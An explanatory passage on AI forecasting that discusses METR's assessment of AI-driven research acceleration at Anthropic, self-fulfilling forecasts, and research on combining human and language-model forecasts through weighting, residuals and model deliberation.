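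AI ratings do not always make AI look better. In January 2026, the Anthropic Economic Index had Claude read conversations to estimate how often Claude succeeded at various tasks, and the estimated success rate fell as tasks got longer. According to The Decoder, counting those failures led Anthropic to halve its forecast of AI's effect on productivity, a result that a self-serving rater would have been unlikely to produce.

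Human ratings also have problems. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Replacing Claude's opinion with that of the engineers who use it would therefore not settle the question.

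METR later made its own assessment by examining about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This supports the general claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

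METR compared the pace of improvement with the pace a year earlier, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. This can be true even if METR's estimate is also right. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI's help caused 70% of the increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.3, so AI would have made it about 1.5 times as fast. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to treat the two statements as estimates of the same quantity, whether they seem to conflict or agree.

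A computer can calculate some measures of progress, such as pretraining loss, without relying on ratings or anyone's judgment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between e², or 7.4, equally likely options. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. The measure leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

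AI ratings also can't explain why forecasts underestimated AI progress, because AI progressed faster than most people expected on measures that don't depend on such ratings. A program can check answers to FrontierMath problems, tests can show whether code works, and revenue comes from paying customers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI progress can also affect that progress. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* points out that if forecasters announce a high risk, people may take measures that reduce it. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 30% if nobody acts, and every two percentage points of published risk lead to precautions that remove one point of real risk. If forecasters publish 30%, the real risk falls to 15%, and they will look like alarmists. The only accurate forecast is 20%, because publishing it lowers the risk by 10 points, to 20%. Forecasters could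 instead report the risk if nobody acts, but nobody could score that forecast once people had acted.

Warnings can also bring the danger closer by attracting money and talent to AI. The essay cites a February 2023 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that human-level AI could kill everyone, with having done more than anyone to accelerate its development. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one man's account, which he may have meant to sting, and it concerns arguments about AI more than forecasts with specific dates. Still, Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account is reasonable evidence that warnings can have this effect.

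Todd found that AI company leaders' forecasts were closer to the truth than superforecasters', but leaders can influence what they forecast. A chief executive who predicts much better AI within a year also sets the budget for building it, so the prediction is partly a plan, and it may help raise the money to carry it out. Leaders also see unreleased models. Their better record therefore doesn't prove that they would forecast well about things they neither control nor see, and it gives other forecasters only a limited reason to copy them.

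Some people want forecasts and measurements to affect the pace of AI, which is the clearest sign that they may soon do so. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. When Anthropic published the 26% estimate, it said it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on their pace. None of this shows that a forecast has slowed AI progress yet. METR was still collecting data when Amodei made his appeal, and it found acceleration.

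If companies did agree to such limits, extending trend lines, the method that has served AI forecasters best, would start to fail. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took trend lines seriously have a good record on what AI can do but a much poorer one on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly determine what happens to AI. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and, roughly, the size of the largest training run of 2024, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. With those limits in place, a forecaster who had learned from the past four years to extend trend lines would predict faster progress than occurs, and so would an AI that had learned the same lesson from the same record.

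## Which ways of combining human and AI forecasts keep their separate information?

Once people have moved their forecasts towards an AI's, the new forecasts no longer show what they thought before. The simplest way to keep that information is to record each person's private forecast before revealing the AI's. People can then revise their forecasts, and the organiser stores both numbers. A formula can combine the private forecasts with the AI's, giving the AI's as much weight as its past accuracy justifies.

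### Recording a private forecast first

Suppose five people privately put an event at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and an AI puts it at 70%. Each person then moves halfway to the AI's forecast, so the revised forecasts run from 45% to 65%. Suppose also that on similar past questions the most accurate combination gave the AI a weight of 20% and the average private forecast a weight of 80%, which would make 46% the best forecast here.

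| Procedure | Weight on the AI | Forecast | Expected loss in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the private forecasts | 0% | 40% | 0.004 |
| Combine private forecasts and AI by formula | 20% | 46% | 0 |
| Average the revised forecasts | 50% | 55% | 0.008 |
| Average the revised forecasts, then average again with the AI | 75% | 62.5% | 0.027 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. An organiser who has only the revised forecasts may add the AI as another source, although it already supplies half of their average. If she knew that everyone had moved exactly halfway toward the AI's forecast, she could work back from 55% to 40%. Otherwise, she can't tell whether someone who reports 55% started at 40% and moved halfway, or started at 55% and ignored the AI.

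In the earlier example of a hundred people with independent errors, combining their private forecasts with the AI's by formula would give an error slightly below 2 points, compared with 5.1 if everyone moved halfway toward the AI's forecast. If the people shared a 10-point error that the AI didn't, both methods would do equally well. An organiser who has the private forecasts can choose the AI's weight for the whole crowd, whereas people who revise their own forecasts each choose the weight that seems best for themselves.

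The revised forecasts are still worth keeping. Someone who usually moves halfway toward the AI's forecast but refuses to move on one question may know something the AI doesn't. In the pilot on the earnings site Estimize, revising after seeing other people's forecasts did not make the averages less accurate overall, so discarding revisions isn't obviously right.

This procedure takes more of people's time, and they may anchor on their first number. It also works cleanly only once per question, because on a site where people update for months, anyone who has seen the AI's forecast in March can't give a fully private one in June. And if people ask a chatbot before they enter their private forecasts, those forecasts will look independent when they aren't.

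For yes-or-no decisions, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a rule in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, but the second person works only on the disagreements. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the rule is right 89.6% of the time. If the people are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, the rule is right 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. The rule also treats forecasts of 55% and 95% as the same answer, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs a probability.

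### Choosing the weight

A weighted pool starts from the forecast already available and moves part of the way to the AI's. If *g* is the market's or crowd's forecast and *f* is the AI's, the combined forecast is

*g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

where λ is a weight of advice that a formula sets. If *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), the value of λ that would have given the best Brier score on past questions is

λ = average of (*f* − *g*)(*y* − *g*) / average of (*f* − *g*)²

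The numerator is positive if the AI tends to be above the crowd when the crowd is too low and below it when the crowd is too high. An AI whose disagreements are unrelated to the crowd's mistakes gets a weight of zero, even if it is accurate overall.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question had an outside forecast, usually from a market or crowd and sometimes from a statistical model. Four openly available language models from OpenAI and Meta forecast the same questions without search tools or access to the outside forecast. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for the outside forecasts after a correction for their past biases. The combination scored 0.073, a 3.35% improvement, which is about what removing a 5-point error from every forecast would achieve.

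The gain depended on where the outside forecast came from. On INFER, a forecasting site with a relatively small crowd, the combination improved the Brier score by 0.0048, and on Manifold by 0.0037. On Polymarket the gain was 0.0004 and could easily have been zero. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked questions by number of participants or trading volume. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least activity and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market puts an interest-rate cut at 70% and all four models forecast 55%, the combined forecast is 67% with the first weight and 69.6% with the second.

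These results come from old questions, and the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, although every question dated from at least a month after the models' stated training cutoffs. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was similar (0.0023), but the 95% interval ran from a slight loss to a gain of 0.0049. There is decent evidence that weak models can improve a good crowd forecast, but the finding is not yet confirmed.

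Estimating weights also requires a history of resolved questions. Tiwari and colleagues' formula gives the AI no weight until 150 questions have resolved. After that, it combines a weight estimated from all sources with a separate weight for each source, and the two count equally once a source has 50 resolved questions. One set of weights for all sources would have captured a little over half of the 3.35%. More elaborate methods, including a machine-learning model that adjusted the weights to each question, did not do detectably better. An organiser with a few hundred resolved questions can probably get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet.

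In one experiment, including the outside forecast in the prompt improved the models' own Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but reduced the improvement available from combining the models' forecasts with the outside one by 53%. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had also become more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. So it is better to show an AI the market price if its forecast will be used alone, and to hide the price if someone already has it and wants to know what the AI can add.

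*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Bridgewater's AI system adds to market prices. On a set of questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. The best combination gave the AI a third of the weight and scored 0.106. The weights used for each question were fitted to the other questions.

On ForecastBench's market questions, where the AI system beat the market price (0.075 against 0.097), the fitted weights were about 87% for the AI and 14% for the price. The combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The 95% interval for the price's weight ran from 0 to 58%, so the data can't rule out that the price should have had a substantial weight, although Alur and colleagues conclude that it added nothing. The loss of 0.004 might come from estimating a small weight imprecisely.

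Any weighted average will also be too cautious if the forecasters have separate evidence. In the earlier example, a person and an AI both forecast 69.2% after reading the same report and each finding one more item, while someone with all three items would forecast 77.1%. Forecasters can correct for this by raising the odds of the average to a power above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. Here the right power is 1.5. It would be 2 if the two had no evidence in common and 1 if they had exactly the same evidence. Alur and colleagues use a fixed power of √3, or about 1.73, which would give 80.3% in this example.

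That correction improved their system's Brier score on a set of ForecastBench questions from 0.114 to 0.108. It probably helped because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, not because the system's ten runs had much separate evidence. The correction would be dangerous if applied to people who have all just moved towards the same AI's forecast, because it would make the combined forecast more confident than their agreement justifies.

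### Using only what the AI adds

Another approach removes the part of the AI's forecast that the human forecast already predicts. Suppose a forecaster's records show that when she forecasts 70%, the AI typically forecasts 62%, because its forecasts are less extreme than hers. If the AI forecasts 62% today, that adds no new information and she should stay at 70%, while simple averaging would pull her down to 66%. If it forecasts 72%, that is 10 points higher than expected, and only those 10 points count as new information. With a weight of 0.3 on them, she moves to 73%. If it forecasts 56%, that is 6 points lower than expected, so she moves down to 68.2%, even though the AI's forecast is also above 50%.

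Byun and Wilder call this surprise the residual. With *h* for the human forecast and both forecasts measured from their averages, it is

residual = *f* − [covariance(*h*, *f*) / variance(*h*)] × *h*

and the combined forecast is *h* plus *b* times the residual. If the forecaster knew exactly how accurate the AI was, this would be another way to write a weighted pool. The method is designed for people who don't know. She can compute the residual without waiting for any outcomes, because it needs only a set of questions that both she and the AI have answered. For *b*, she takes the smallest value consistent with the least accurate AI she considers plausible. The combination then can't be expected to do worse than her own forecast, as long as that lower limit is right and the AI's errors don't overlap too much with hers.

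This caution limits how much accuracy the AI can add. On the 43 social science experiments, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0104. Scaling them to fit past results, which corrected the forecasters' habitual exaggeration, cut this to 0.0052. Adding the AI's residual then cut it only to 0.0051. On ForecastBench the residual made no difference, but many of the outcomes in those data appear to be miscoded.

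Byun and Wilder also asked the models to reason differently from people, hoping to make the models' errors less like people's. Telling GPT-5-mini to be contrarian raised its own error on the social science experiments by almost a quarter. But the correlation between its errors and people's fell from 0.22 to −0.34, and the error of the combined forecast fell to 0.0049, the best result in that set. With only 43 experiments, the differences are too small to rely on, but they fit the theory that an AI can become more useful in combination with human forecasts while becoming a worse forecaster itself. None of the other prompts made the correlation negative, so asking for originality is not a reliable way to achieve this.

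### Why some mixed groups win and others don't

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, found that groups of 2 to 16 were more accurate when they included both people and language models than when they included only one or the other. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but people's answers were more varied. The task was to judge news headlines chosen to provoke ethnic and gender bias, which is quite different from forecasting events such as a ceasefire.

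*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found no such gain in a forecasting tournament where people and models ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and the final sums raised. The best of three investors with MBAs reached 0.45, and a crowd of 346 managers reached 0.19. Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone.

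An equal average can lose simply because it gives the weaker forecaster too much weight, so this result alone doesn't show that the investor had nothing to add. The published figures allow a rough check. An equal average of two standardised rankings with accuracies of *a* and *b*, and a correlation of *r* with each other, has an accuracy of

(*a* + *b*) / √(2 + 2*r*)

For this to equal 0.67, *r* must be about 0.58. At that correlation, even the best weights would give 0.74, the same as the model alone, so the investor's ranking seems to have contained almost nothing useful that the model's lacked. If the same investor's ranking had correlated at only 0.2 with the model's, an equal average would have reached 0.77.

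All of these correlations are uncertain because they come from only 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues also picked the best investor and the best model after seeing the results. The investor and the model had read the same project descriptions, and an investor who knew the founders or had tried the product might have had more to contribute. In both the headline study and the tournament, the label "hybrid" is a poor guide to whether a group will do well. An organiser needs to know how accurate each side is and how much they overlap, and can measure both only from forecasts that the two sides made separately.

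### Letting models read each other's reasons

A formula can combine forecasters' conclusions, but it can't detect that one of them has misread a deadline. Discussion can reveal such mistakes, but it risks herding. AI models are the easiest forecasters to test, because researchers can run the same group with and without discussion.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three models. Each model first forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups contained three copies of one of these models. Schneider and Schramm scored forecasts by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

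| Group of three | Log loss before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The gain in the first row is like raising the typical probability on the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. With four tests, one p-value of 0.017 is only moderate evidence. But the contrast between the mixed groups and the copies is more convincing than either result alone. When all members had the same information, the changes in the mixed groups and the copies differed by 0.04, roughly two and a half standard errors. The copies also had a second chance to think and didn't improve, so a second chance can't explain the mixed groups' gain. The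 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that Schneider and Schramm did not measure whether the mixed models' errors differed more.

Giving the models different information had no clear effect, probably because the information was poor. It consisted of short summaries of comments by Metaculus users, and the models' first forecasts were no better with them than without. So the experiment couldn't show whether discussion helps models pool their information.

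*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of that. The researchers collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 Polymarket questions and gave them to three copies of a small OpenAI model. They gave the most relevant half to all three copies and divided the rest among them, so that each copy had some documents the others lacked. The copies forecast, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The final formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to those further from 50%.

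| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Split evidence, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Split evidence, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| Split evidence, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |
| Split evidence, two exchanges | 0.196 |
| Everyone sees all the evidence, one exchange | 0.193 |

In experiments by Li and colleagues, private evidence alone was not enough to stop copies of a model from converging. The researchers conclude that models with identical evidence merely herd, and that splitting the evidence prevents this. The first claim has some support. When every copy saw all the evidence, one exchange removed over 90% of the variance between their forecasts. It removed 73% when the evidence was split but every copy received the most relevant documents. When the researchers instead distributed all the documents at random, the variance again fell by over 90%, although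 each copy still had private documents.

The benefit of splitting is also less certain than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues ran their main version three times and got an average of 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 was better than a typical run. The 0.193 for fully shared evidence is within one standard deviation of that average. The evidence that discussion helps is stronger, since the three-run average without it was 0.208, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, improved from 0.184 to 0.163 with it.

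The gap between exchanging reasons and exchanging only numbers also looks larger than the noise. Li and colleagues' proof that exchanging numbers alone can only lose information assumes that each model's revisions depend only on its own earlier forecast. But each model also sees forecasts based on documents it hasn't read, and those forecasts carry some information about the documents. In the cascade example, later forecasters could work out earlier forecasters' private clues from the probabilities they posted. Such inferences are possible, but the models here seem to have been bad at making them.

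*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about bare numbers. Models that could see other models' current recommendations moved away from their independent judgments four to nine times as far as people did in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on song downloads. These multiples are rough because the tasks differed. Models trained to reason before answering herded less than the others.

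Alur and colleagues compared discussion with a formula more directly, using a system that forecasts each question ten times. A simple average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 (lower is better). When a language model read all ten and wrote its own synthesis, the score was 0.1168. When it had to pick the best one, the score was 0.1191, hardly better than a single run. Only a supervisor that searched the web to settle points of disagreement beat the average, scoring 0.1125, and it replaced the average only when it was highly confident in its revision. The differences are small, but their order makes sense because a search might find new evidence, which rereading the same ten forecasts does not provide.

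Discussion also makes it harder to tell who contributed what. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by having each AI agent submit its own forecast. The system gives an agent weight only after comparing its accuracy with that of a simple reference forecast. The same rule would suit a mixed team of people and models. If everyone records a forecast before the discussion, the team can later check whether the discussion helped and whose forecasts deserved more weight.

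### Would reasons without numbers help people?

An AI could show people its evidence without its probability. People would then have no number to copy or anchor on, and would have to weigh the evidence themselves. No published experiment appears to have compared forecasts from people who see only an AI's reasons with forecasts from people who see only its number. The model in Ming's side experiment also didn't give its answers, but it asked questions instead of presenting evidence.

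The closest result comes from a study of factual questions rather than forecasts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Others heard from a single copy, which they could question and which argued for the false statement half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

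The debate's readers started below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers had recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Even if the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing in a group that small, so the result is encouraging but weak. It matters for forecasting because an AI that explains its own forecast usually argues for one side, like the single copy whose listeners did not improve.

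Hiding the AI's number may not hide its forecast, because a reader who sees five reasons to expect a ceasefire and one to doubt it can roughly guess the number. Reasons can also produce shared errors on their own, since a thousand people who read the same misleading argument will tend to be wrong in the same direction. An organiser could give different people different parts of the AI's evidence, as Li and colleagues did with models, and collect their forecasts before they talk. Individual forecasts would probably get worse because each person would know less, but the average could draw on all of the evidence without everyone relying on the same argument.
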